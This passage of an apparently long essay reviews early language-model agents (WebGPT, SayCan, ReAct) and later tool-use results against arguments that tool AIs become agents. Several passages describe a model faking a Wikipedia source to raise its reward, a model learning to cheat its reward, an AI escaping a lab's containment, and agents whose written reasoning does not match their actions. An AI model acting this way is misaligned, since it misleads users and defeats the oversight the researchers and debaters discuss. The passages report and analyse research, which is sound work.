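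Its evaluation was cleaner in that the researchers compared it with a model of the same kind that had trained on the same conversations but could not search, and neither model had trained on human preferences. People who chatted with the two systems marked 46.5% of the replies as knowledgeable with search and 38.6% without. They marked 5.3% as factually incorrect with search and 7.1% without, but with about 750 replies from each system, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

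Komeili and colleagues also ran the first network's queries on a stored copy of the web, using a neural network instead of Bing to search it. The system then predicted people's actual replies no better than the model without search. The predictions improved when Bing picked the pages, even though their text came from the same stored copy. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from Bing's ranking, and rather little from writing a query.

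Neither team compared a browsing model with an identical model that is simply given the top few search results for the question, though that comparison would test the performance argument most directly. WebGPT's long browsing sessions may have improved its answers a great deal, but we can't tell how much from its results.

### Reinforcement learning came second

The third prediction was that reinforcement learning would beat copying and prompting. Nakano and colleagues trained a version of WebGPT with reinforcement learning, and 58% of the time judges preferred its answers to those of the version trained only by copying.

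Reinforcement learning beat copying, with its answers preferred 58% of the time, but best-of-64 beat copying by more, at 68%. On the reward model's scale, a 68% preference is a lead of about 0.75 points and a 58% preference a lead of about 0.32. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought little further benefit, and the researchers left it out of the three models they evaluated in full. They also mention that carefully tuning the copying model had closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the reinforcement learning model.

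They suggest several reasons for this. A system with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and judge with hindsight which were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from copying and best-of-n systems, which may have made its mistakes easier to exploit through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's behaviour less varied, which reduces the benefit of making 64 attempts.

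Imitating human demonstrations alone also looked unpromising. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by only about 0.13 points, which means the resulting answers would be preferred 53% of the time. Another 6,000 demonstrations would have taken about 1,500 hours of human work.

On a strict reading, then, WebGPT counts against the prediction. But best-of-64 multiplies the computation for every question by 64, while most of the computation for reinforcement learning happens once, during training. Nakano and colleagues found reinforcement learning somewhat useful when less computation was available for each answer. A company with millions of users faces that limit, and companies did later train commercial browsing agents by reinforcement learning.

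### An answer for a person to read

WebGPT provides almost no evidence about the first prediction, that users will want a system to act for them rather than advise them. OpenAI did not sell WebGPT, and the judges were paid to say which of two texts was better. Nobody chose between a system that gave advice and one that acted on it, because WebGPT's final product was always text. By Karnofsky's test, it was still a tool, with a set of permitted lookups.

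WebGPT's best-known descendant, ChatGPT, was even less of an agent. Jacob Hilton, another of WebGPT's leaders, spent the first half of 2022 on a version that people could chat with, according to the *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an article by the science writer Chris Patrick based on an interview with him. In Patrick's account, Hilton handed the project to Schulman when he left OpenAI, and it eventually became ChatGPT. ChatGPT could not browse the web when it came out in November 2022, but it still gained more than a million users.

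The evidence is mixed on the fourth prediction, about taking people out of the loop. Nobody approved WebGPT's searches and clicks, but nobody ever had, so the share of actions that a person approved could not fall. Mistakes in browsing also did little harm, since a bad click used up one action out of a hundred.

The citations were meant to help humans with the checking that was still left to them. A reader could open the sources, and a researcher could go through every step of the browsing. But Nakano and colleagues warned that citations also make an answer look more authoritative, and that people tend to rely too much on automated systems. If readers see references and stop checking them, the human check disappears even though nobody decided to remove it.

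### Why OpenAI built it

Hilton has described himself as the project lead, though the paper lists him, Reiichiro Nakano, Suchir Balaji and Schulman as joint leaders. He says his motives were truthfulness and scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to check AI work they could not easily judge alone. WebGPT was a small case of that problem, because a contractor who knows nothing about a scientific question can't tell whether an answer is right but can often tell whether the quoted passages support it.

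The fullest account is Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He proposed that researchers practise on language models before they had to make much more powerful systems do what people want. Their first target would be "negligent falsehoods", statements unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known it. In the *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, he says "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice".

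Two things support Hilton's account, though people can give flattering reasons for their work afterwards. The original paper, published months before anyone asked Hilton to defend his motives, thanks the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project. The team also paid for thousands of hours of human judgement on questions that are hard to mark. If it had only wanted a more accurate model, it could have stayed with trivia, which software can score automatically. Hilton similarly says he would not have expected a version of WebGPT aimed purely at capabilities to focus nearly as much on human feedback.

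Schulman put more weight on agency. On TalkRL he named two interesting things about WebGPT, first the question of whether language models could become "a kind of agent" and then truthfulness. The web contains plenty of essays and conversations but few records of people carrying out a task step by step, so it was unclear whether a language model could work that way. He traced the idea partly to World of Bits, an early OpenAI project in which a system tried to operate a web browser from the pixels on the screen. It worked badly, and OpenAI dropped it for several years. Language models that could read the text of web pages made it worth trying again.

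This states the curiosity explanation very clearly. It also means that people at OpenAI wanted browser agents for years before they could build one that worked, as Gwern would expect.

Commercial motives are harder to find, but not absent. Nakano and colleagues open by saying that such systems could become one of the main ways people learn about the world. Hilton acknowledged that making language models more truthful was economically valuable, and listed this as a possible harm because it could attract more investment in larger models. He wanted truthful models to be competitive with the best systems of their time. He hoped that within a few years users could text an assistant to request any reasonable task that it could do through text-based interfaces without side effects in the real world.

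That is a fairly agentic assistant for a research programme about truth. Hilton's team gave the model more to do partly because a record of its browsing and quotations made its work easier to check, a reason that was neither economic nor about performance.

### The argument over web access

The paper also discusses the risks of giving a model access to the live web, both during training and afterwards. Nakano and colleagues imagine a model that can fill in forms and edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. No demonstrator would have taught it to do this, but if it happened to do so during reinforcement learning, the higher score would probably make it do it again. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to find a way around those limits. They thought developers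 should face a growing burden of proof before giving more capable models web access, even in training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it tried to exploit its access.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was not enough. In an exchange with Hilton and Christiano in August 2022, he called WebGPT approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet" and said this was about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risk. He did not think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself, but his main fear was that WebGPT would lead more people to do the same with stronger models. He mentioned that Adept, the company behind ACT-1, already seemed to be doing something similar. Reinforcement learning on the internet rewards a model for acting effectively where its actions can have permanent effects and people can hardly supervise them.

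Habryka's description fits the experiments better than the finished system. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on the live web, but their best model was not trained that way. Christiano also pointed out that the reward depended on human judgements of answers, not on long chains of consequences on the internet. Neither point does much to address the worry about what others would do next.

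Hilton had already addressed this concern in his essay earlier that year. He argued that more capable AI systems need less access to cause harm, so restrictions would have to be severe to make much difference, and they would hold back research. He thought it was better to discover bad behaviour while the stakes were low. But he suggested thinking carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Habryka replied that partial restrictions could still bring partial benefits, for example by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people. He also thought that a company in OpenAI's position should accept the drawbacks of keeping its systems contained.

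Christiano defended WebGPT by arguing that most of the danger comes from making models smarter. For a given amount of useful work, he preferred a less intelligent model with more freedom to act to a more intelligent one kept in a box, because a laboratory that relied on the box would face a catastrophe if the system ever got out. He added that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat on its reward, researchers would learn a lot from the example with almost no harm done.

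This is a good argument if giving a model tools reduces the demand for smarter models. But if agents are as profitable as Gwern expects, they could bring in the money to build smarter models. Habryka made nearly this point when he said WebGPT seemed close to commercial application and could greatly increase the economic returns from AI. Christiano thought nearly all the acceleration came from building larger models or from products that attract money and attention. He thought the best case against WebGPT was that it was "a cool thing to do with AI" and might draw more people into the area. He wasn't sure how large that effect was, but he did not think publishing the work had done net harm.

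The two men disagreed about whether WebGPT was a mistake, but neither expected capable models to be limited to giving advice for long. Christiano thought that any period when powerful AI systems existed but nobody yet used them for the work they could do would be very short, and not particularly desirable.

Christiano also said that he had talked to the team early on, when they were wondering about the risks, and told them that the case for serious risk was very weak. He believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if the arguments against it had been stronger, though he admitted that he knew only indirectly how OpenAI made its decisions. If he was right, competition did not force OpenAI to build WebGPT. But stopping it would not have kept language models off the web, since, as another participant in the exchange noted, Facebook had already connected one. Facebook's system could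 do much less, but Komeili and colleagues had ended their paper on it by calling internet access a natural step towards machine learning that interacts with the world, and had proposed goal-directed tasks as future work.

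## SayCan, April 2022: a language model that chooses a robot's next step

Four months after WebGPT, researchers at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots used a language model to direct a robot in an office kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, called SayCan. The robot had wheels, one arm and a camera. It could already carry out short commands such as "pick up the sponge", but it could not work out what to do when someone said they had spilled a drink and asked for help.

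A language model has the opposite problem, because its training text contains plenty about cleaning up spills but nothing about what is in this kitchen or what this robot can do. It might well suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one in the room or the robot can't work it.

### Two scores for every skill

The researchers gave the robot a list of skills, each a short task described in words, such as "find a sponge". They drew up 551 skills, from picking up objects to opening drawers, and used the ones that worked best. Before each step, SayCan gives every skill two scores.

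The first score comes from the language model. A program prompts it with some example plans, the person's request and the start of a numbered list, then reads the probability the model gives to each skill's description as the next item. The model does not have to write anything, unlike WebGPT, which wrote its own commands. A vacuum cleaner can't come up, because none of the available skills involves one.

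The second score comes from a value function, a network that estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot tries it now. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. An attempt counted as successful if at least two of three people who watched the video agreed that it was. "Pick up the apple" therefore scores high when there is an apple in front of the robot and low when the robot is crossing empty floor.

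SayCan multiplies the two scores, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

chance that the skill advances the task ∝ chance that it succeeds now × chance that it is the right next step

Suppose the robot has just heard about the spilled drink and can't yet see a sponge. The scores below are invented, but the arithmetic is SayCan's:

| Skill | Language model: is it the right next step? | Value function: will it succeed now? | Product |
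|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The robot goes to look for a sponge because that step scores highest when the language model's score is multiplied by the value function's. With the language model's scores alone, it would reach for a sponge that isn't there, and with the value function's alone, it would drive to the trash can.

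Once the robot has found a sponge, the program adds "find a sponge" to the plan in the prompt and scores every skill again. Picking up the sponge might now get 0.70 from the language model and 0.85 from the value function, for a product of about 0.60, and the robot picks it up. This repeats until "done" scores highest. In the real system, the full plan was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and stop, so the person still had to do the wiping.

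The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. That is reasonable for a failed search, but a robot that knocks over a second drink has made things worse, and the formula treats both failures alike. This matters little in a kitchen full of soda cans and apples, but it would matter a lot in a hospital.

### 101 instructions in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, first in a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills and then in a real office kitchen. The instructions ranged from "let go of the coke can" to requests that took more than ten steps. Three people judged whether each plan would carry out the instruction, and three watched whether the robot succeeded. A plan or attempt counted as a success if at least two of the three agreed that it was.

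The main language model was Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. The researchers also tried FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| System | Right plans | Tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| SayCan with FLAN | 70% | 61% |
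| PaLM without the value function | 67% | – |
| PaLM writing freely, each step matched to the nearest skill | 74% | – |

The robot completed few tasks without a language model to plan for it. When the researchers fed the whole request directly into the network that controls its movements, it completed none. When they used simpler software to match the request to the most similar command or sequence of commands, it completed 9% of the tasks, all of which required only a single skill.

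The value function helped less than Ahn and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that it nearly doubles performance. In their results, it raises the number of correct plans from 68 to 85 out of 101, so it would be more accurate to say that it roughly halves the errors. The largest gain was on instructions that depend on the situation, such as a request to put the coke on the counter when the robot may or may not already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these eleven correctly, while PaLM without the value function planned only two. PaLM did better overall when it could write freely, getting 75 plans right, which is close enough to 85 that luck could account for some of the difference.

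SayCan did worst on long tasks, planning 73% of them correctly and completing 47%, or seven out of fifteen. Most of the bad plans stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. Even with a correct plan, a robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps will complete an eight-step task only about 66% of the time. SayCan also had no good way to recover, because the language model received no feedback when a step failed.

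SayCan also had trouble with requests such as one for a snack that isn't an apple. It could handle some of these if PaLM first wrote a sentence explaining what the person wanted and then scored the skills with that sentence in the prompt. The paper reports a few successes but no success rate.

### An agent that acquired a tool

SayCan looks like a clear case of a text predictor becoming an agent. It chooses an action, and a robot performs it without anyone approving it first. It also closely resembles Karnofsky's short program for an agent, which scores the possible actions and then does the best one. The researchers could have turned SayCan into a tool by having it display the scores instead of acting on them, but then a person would have had to do the physical work, such as fetching a sponge.

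The language model changed very little, however. Ahn and colleagues did not retrain PaLM for the robot, and it only ranked a fixed list at each step. The robot was already an agent by Karnofsky's definition, since it carried out the movements it selected, but it lacked a way to turn a vague request into a sequence of commands. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the language model made the robot better at planning and at handling underspecified requests, but did not change the directness of its impact. It is therefore at least as natural to describe SayCan as an existing agent gaining a tool as to say that a tool was turned into an agent.

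Gwern's prediction was about the second of these. He expected people to start with systems that give advice, then find the human step in the middle too slow or too expensive. The Google kitchen had no such step to remove, because nobody had been relaying PaLM's plans to a robot.

Still, SayCan shows that turning a language model into part of an agent takes little work. Chalmers had suggested in 2020 that GPT-3 might serve as an engine inside agents, and Ahn and colleagues released a version of SayCan in which GPT-3 plans for a simulated arm that sorts blocks into bowls. OpenAI's customers used the same text predictor for writing. Anyone with a list of skills and some way to tell which ones were possible could also use it as a planner.

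The evidence on the performance argument, that acting makes a system reason better, is also mixed. The team's real and simulated robots learned the value functions by trial and error, and these functions improved the plans. But PaLM learned nothing from the robots' experience, and Ahn and colleagues leave open whether a language model could. The robot also succeeded more often with skills learned by copying human operators than with skills learned through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was most useful for judging which skill would work. WebGPT had ended up with a similar arrangement, in which a model trained by copying people did the browsing and a second model picked the best result.

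### Better language models, better robots

The comparison between PaLM and FLAN gives Gwern's argument more support. When Ahn and colleagues replaced FLAN with PaLM and kept the robot's skills the same, the share of correct plans rose from 70% to 84%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 61% to 74%. They said this was the first time anyone could see better language models lead to a similar improvement in robotics.

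If that holds generally, robot makers have a strong reason to use language models. Teaching a robot new movements takes human operators, simulators and people to judge videos. Language models improve anyway because other customers pay for them, and the robot maker only has to switch to the newer model. Each improvement in a product for writing text would then also give robot makers more reason to let it direct machines.

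This is only one comparison, though, and PaLM differed from FLAN in its training data as well as its size. When the researchers tested planning without the robot, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did nearly as well as the full one, so size may not explain the difference between PaLM's results and FLAN's.

The robot's physical skills also limited how much a better planner could help. In the real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct but the robot completed only 60% of the tasks, so about a quarter of the correct plans failed in execution. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. Ahn and colleagues named the range and reliability of the skills as the main bottleneck. A better gripper would probably have helped a company with this robot in 2022 more than a better language model.

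### What became of Everyday Robots

Ahn and colleagues present their work as an answer to the research question of how a robot can use the everyday knowledge in a language model. They don't mention customers or competitors, and they plan only further research. On this evidence alone, the curiosity explanation fits SayCan well.

But the robot came from a company with a commercial purpose. The company's head, Hans Peter Brøndmo, described the goal in *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* (2021) as a general-purpose robot that could learn to sort trash, wipe café tables and tidy chairs, and in the more distant future help older people stay independent. According to Warehouse Automation's *Why is Alphabet spending millions for robots to perform chores* (2021), reprinted from *Wired*, the robot was eventually supposed to make more economic sense than "a bored and underpaid human", and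 Google had been pursuing the idea for more than a decade.

This is the economic argument in its simplest form, except that the robot competed with human cleaners, who are cheap, reliable and good with their hands. Gwern compares an agent with a tool that advises a person, but people don't want advice on how to wipe a table.

Alphabet announced about 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, and Everyday Robots was one of the few projects it disbanded, according to The Robot Report. Everyday Robots had trained more than a hundred robots. Fortune (2023) reported that they had been wiping tables and separating recycling in Google's cafeterias. Some of the staff and technology moved to Google's research division.

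So commercial pressure to sell something soon or keep up with a rival does not explain SayCan very well. A firm that believed it was in a close race for household robots would hardly have closed its robot company ten months after the paper came out. The closure doesn't refute Gwern, since he expected people to prefer agents only when the agents aren't considerably worse than the alternative, and this one was. In Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024), Brøndmo still called robots with AI "an enormous economic opportunity" and worried that Silicon Valley would not be patient enough to win it.

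Work on giving robots a language model also continued after the company closed. Microsoft announced research on using ChatGPT to instruct robots in the same week that the closure became public, according to eMarketer's *Alphabet-subsidiary Everyday Robots powers down amid zealous budget cuts*.

### Language models and robots in late 2026

In SayCan, the language model did not control the robot's movements directly. By late 2026 this separation was no longer necessary, and it may have become a handicap. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, an article for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model chose from a list of preset motions by their descriptions, roughly as in SayCan, it succeeded 25% of the time. When it steered the arms directly using camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, at a cost of about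 $5 per attempt. The gap is very large, though the results come from one robot in one set-up.

In November, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reported a broader test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then faced ten new scenes per task, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts from a conveyor onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages on the way. But as in the Google kitchen, physical execution lagged well behind planning. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry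 ended up in the washing machine.

General models have nevertheless overtaken many systems built for robots. They hold the top two places in the ranking of robot controllers in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could do reliably, meaning in at least four out of five attempts, rose from a quarter to 43% in three months. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

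This is much closer to what Gwern described than SayCan was. People now start with a general language model and connect it to a robot because it turns out to be good at controlling one. The contrast with 2022 is not clear-cut, though, because these models were already software agents before anyone connected them to a robot.

Good advice from a model is also a poor guide to how it will act. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and its written answers would have given a reader almost no warning of this. The researchers designed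 the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Google has gone back to trying to make money from robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Carolina Parada, one of SayCan's authors, announced a new model for controlling them. Google DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). Much as in SayCan, one model keeps track of the whole job and another moves the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive said performance dropped only slightly on the real line, whereas SayCan had lost 14 points between the mock kitchen and the real one.

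The trial was a proof of concept. 宋 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it involved, how long they took or whether the robot kept pace with the line. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the robot makes more economic sense than the worker, the goal Everyday Robots had set itself five years earlier.

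## ReAct, October 2022: does acting make a language model answer better?

Six months after SayCan, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) at Princeton and Google got a language model to look things up without training it to do so. In *ReAct*, they showed PaLM, the model that had planned for Google's robot, a few worked examples of someone alternating between reasoning and acting. They also gave PaLM the same questions without letting it act. This comparison makes ReAct the most direct test, among the four systems, of the performance argument, the claim that a system reasons better when it can choose what to look at.

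### Thoughts as actions

WebGPT had to write its next command straight after reading a page, without first working anything out in writing. ReAct lets the model write out its reasoning. It expands the set of actions the model can take, such as searches, from A to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. Yao and colleagues call an action from L a thought. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return a result, but it stays in the prompt, so it can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

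The model had three commands for looking things up and answering. "Search" returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given title, or five similar titles if no such page existed. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, much like Ctrl+F in a browser. "Finish" submitted an answer. Much better search software existed, but the researchers wanted the model to find things by reasoning about where to look.

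One of the examples they wrote for the prompt is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. It asks how high the land is in the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The search returns a general description that doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the next thought is to look up that phrase. The lookup shows that the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name can mean two regions. The next thought is to use the one in the United States, whose page gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The fifth action submits that range as the answer.

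### The same model with and without searching

Yao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The questions in HotpotQA require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one. In Fever, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell.

Yao and colleagues wrote six examples for HotpotQA and three for Fever, then cut parts out of them to make the other prompts. Standard prompting removes the thoughts, the searches and the search results. Chain-of-thought prompting removes only the searches and their results, leaving the reasoning. An action-only prompt removes just the thoughts, and the researchers compare it loosely to WebGPT.

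| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | Fever (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

Adding actions to reasoning raised the Fever score by 4.6 points and lowered the HotpotQA score by 2.0. The HotpotQA difference is too small to mean much. PaLM with ReAct scored 29.4 on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions that the researchers used for another comparison, and with that many questions chance alone can easily move a score by two points. Still, nothing here suggests that searching helped on HotpotQA, although the questions seem well suited to it.

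Acting alone did worse there than answering directly, at 25.7 against 28.7. PaLM could answer a fair number of the questions from its training, and the crude search often failed to find anything better. Even when a search succeeded, the model had to combine facts from several pages into one answer without writing down the steps. In one example, it gets the answer wrong after three actions, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the complex reasoning needed over what it found. Fever requires less of this reasoning because the answer is always one of three labels. A true claim and a false one may also differ only in a small detail, which makes checking the page more useful.

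In principle, PaLM should never have done worse with searches than without them, because it could have answered from memory as its first action. This is Gwern's superset proof. The result shows why his conditions about learning matter, since nothing had taught PaLM when a search wouldn't help, and all six HotpotQA examples began with a search.

### Fewer invented facts, more failed searches

The researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from ReAct, and the same number of each from reasoning only, to find out what went wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning only and none of ReAct's. But bad reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the failures with reasoning only, and useless search results caused another 23% of ReAct's. The bad reasoning included repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect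 the model repeated itself because it always picked the most likely next word. They also think the fixed alternation of thoughts and actions made its reasoning less flexible.

In the remaining failures, more than a quarter for each method, the model's answer was right but worded differently from the expected one. Some expected answers were also out of date. One HotpotQA question was about the size of a hotel that had since grown, and only ReAct found the current size.

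With reasoning alone, 14% of the correct answers relied on something the model had made up, compared with 6% for ReAct. If these shares hold for the whole test, reasoning alone got about 25.3% of the questions right for sound reasons and ReAct about 25.8%, so ReAct's small disadvantage disappears. This is a rough estimate, with 50 answers in each group, but it suggests that the headline scores understate the benefit of looking things up. A failed search is also less harmful than an invented fact to a reader deciding whether to trust an answer, because the failure is visible in the record.

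### Learning when to look something up

Combining the two methods worked because they tended to fail in different ways. Yao and colleagues tried two rules for switching between them. Under the first, the model starts with ReAct. If it has no answer after seven steps (five for Fever), it stops searching, reasons from memory 21 times and submits the most common answer. This rule did best on HotpotQA. Under the second, which did best on Fever, the model starts with the 21 attempts from memory and searches only if no answer comes up in at least half of them.

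Both rules use repeated attempts, so the fairest comparison is with the most common of 21 answers from reasoning alone. Against that baseline, the gain is 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on Fever. The combinations also needed only three to five attempts from memory to match the score reasoning alone reached with 21.

This is some of the paper's better evidence for the performance argument, because it shows that looking things up helps when the model does it at the right time. But the researchers wrote the rules for when to look things up, and Gwern claims that a system should learn to make such choices.

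The fine-tuning experiment comes closer to that. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct records that ended in a correct answer and trained two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, to reproduce them. They did the same for the other three methods. Before this training, ReAct was the worst of the four on the smaller models, which could not learn to both reason and act from a handful of examples, but afterwards it was the best. The 62-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct beat every prompting method on the full PaLM, which is almost nine times as large.

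Yao and colleagues explain that a model fine-tuned to answer from memory mostly learns particular facts, some of them invented, while a model fine-tuned to search learns a skill it can apply to other questions. The two methods that answered from memory also began to get worse soon after training started. This supports Gwern's argument about learning. The training partly resembled reinforcement learning, because the model learned only from successful attempts, but strictly speaking it was still copying. All the prompting methods remained far behind the best specialised systems.

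### Chores and shopping

ReAct's most striking scores come from two other tests. ALFWorld is a text game where a player does household tasks, such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, by typing commands like "go to coffeetable 1". A game can have more than 50 locations and take more than 50 steps. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the 134 test games, while the best version of a system trained on 100,000 demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where a player has to find items such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. ReAct chose a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more than systems trained to copy people, with or without reinforcement learning. Human experts did so 60% of the time.

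These results give little support to the performance argument. Household tasks and purchases require action, and every system in the comparison acted, so the tests measure how well different agents act rather than whether acting improves answers. If anything, they show that reasoning improves action. With the thoughts removed, PaLM completed at most 45% of the ALFWorld games and 30% of the WebShop purchases.

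These results also count against the prediction that reinforcement learning would be the route to better agents. On WebShop, adding it to imitation learning did not raise the success rate (28.7% with it, 29.1% without it), and a prompted model beat both. But the prompted model, PaLM, had been trained on much of what people have written about lamps and furniture, and the systems trained for the task had not, so this may be a comparison of models more than of methods. The 34-point margin on ALFWorld also somewhat overstates ReAct's advantage. ReAct's average over the six prompts was 57%, and Yao and colleagues mention another team's fine-tuned model that did much better than the trained system in their table. They left it out because that team had trained it on all the types of task together.

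Two years later, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, asked where the gains on ALFWorld came from. In the original experiment, both examples in the prompt always showed the same type of task as the one the model had to do. Verma and colleagues kept the game and changed the examples:

| Success on ALFWorld (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
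|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct prompt | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts placed at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with an irrelevant stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The most damaging result is in the last row. Hardly any model could do one task after seeing examples of another, even though the tasks take place in the same kind of house and share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed only how to put one object somewhere and it had to put two there. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", was enough to lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the examples, not planning.

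They also argue that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. That fits the three OpenAI models but not Claude Opus, whose successes fell by almost half when the thoughts were irrelevant. Yao and colleagues had also found that content mattered with PaLM, whose success rate fell from 71% to 53% when they limited its thoughts to the goal and the current step. How much the content matters seems to depend on the model, but the three OpenAI models and Claude Opus all needed closely matching examples.

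Yao and colleagues also hoped that people could oversee an agent by following its reasoning and correcting it, and they rescued one failing game by editing two thoughts. A person who can do that can supervise an agent with little effort. But Verma and colleagues found that the action immediately after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A supervisor who read only the thoughts would often have been wrong about what the model did next.

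Verma and colleagues tested only planning, so their work does not affect the results on HotpotQA and Fever. Their models also date from early 2024. By 2026, models could usually call a tool after reading its description, without worked examples.

### Tools and answers in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent models answer very hard questions better with tools. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reports three models' scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 60.9% correctly without tools and 65.0% with them. Fable 5 rose from 57.8% to 63.8%, and Opus 5 from 56.6% to 63.6%. Tools removed between a tenth and a sixth of the errors.

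For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, "tools" included web search, opening web pages, running code and a way to keep working through up to three million tokens, according to a summary of Anthropic's documentation headed *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on one. The gain, from 56.8% to 64.7%, is unlikely to come from copied answers, but it could come from searching, calculating or working for longer.

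Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, separated some of these effects. They gave six open models, much smaller than Anthropic's, the same questions under several conditions. In one, the model could only reason. In another, it could call tools in a loop like ReAct's. In a third, the researchers ran the right tool themselves and put its output in the prompt. This is close to the comparison that was missing for WebGPT, between a model that does its own searching and one that simply receives the results. Averaged over the six models, the percentages of correct answers were:

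| Subject | Reasoning only | Model calls the tools | Researchers supply the tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53 | 92 | 99 |
| Written music | 43 | 55 | 59 |
| Financial tables | 70 | 53 | – |
| Mathematics | 77 | 68 | – |

For molecules and music, nearly all the benefit came from the information, and leaving the choice to the model lowered scores by a few points. Qwen3-8B could count the heavy atoms in a molecule with a tool, but when the researchers put the molecule before the question instead of after it, the model tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

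With financial tables and mathematics, no tool could give the answer directly, so the models had to combine several results. Most of them did better without the tools. Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the procedure of using tools, because accuracy also fell when every tool returned only "no information".

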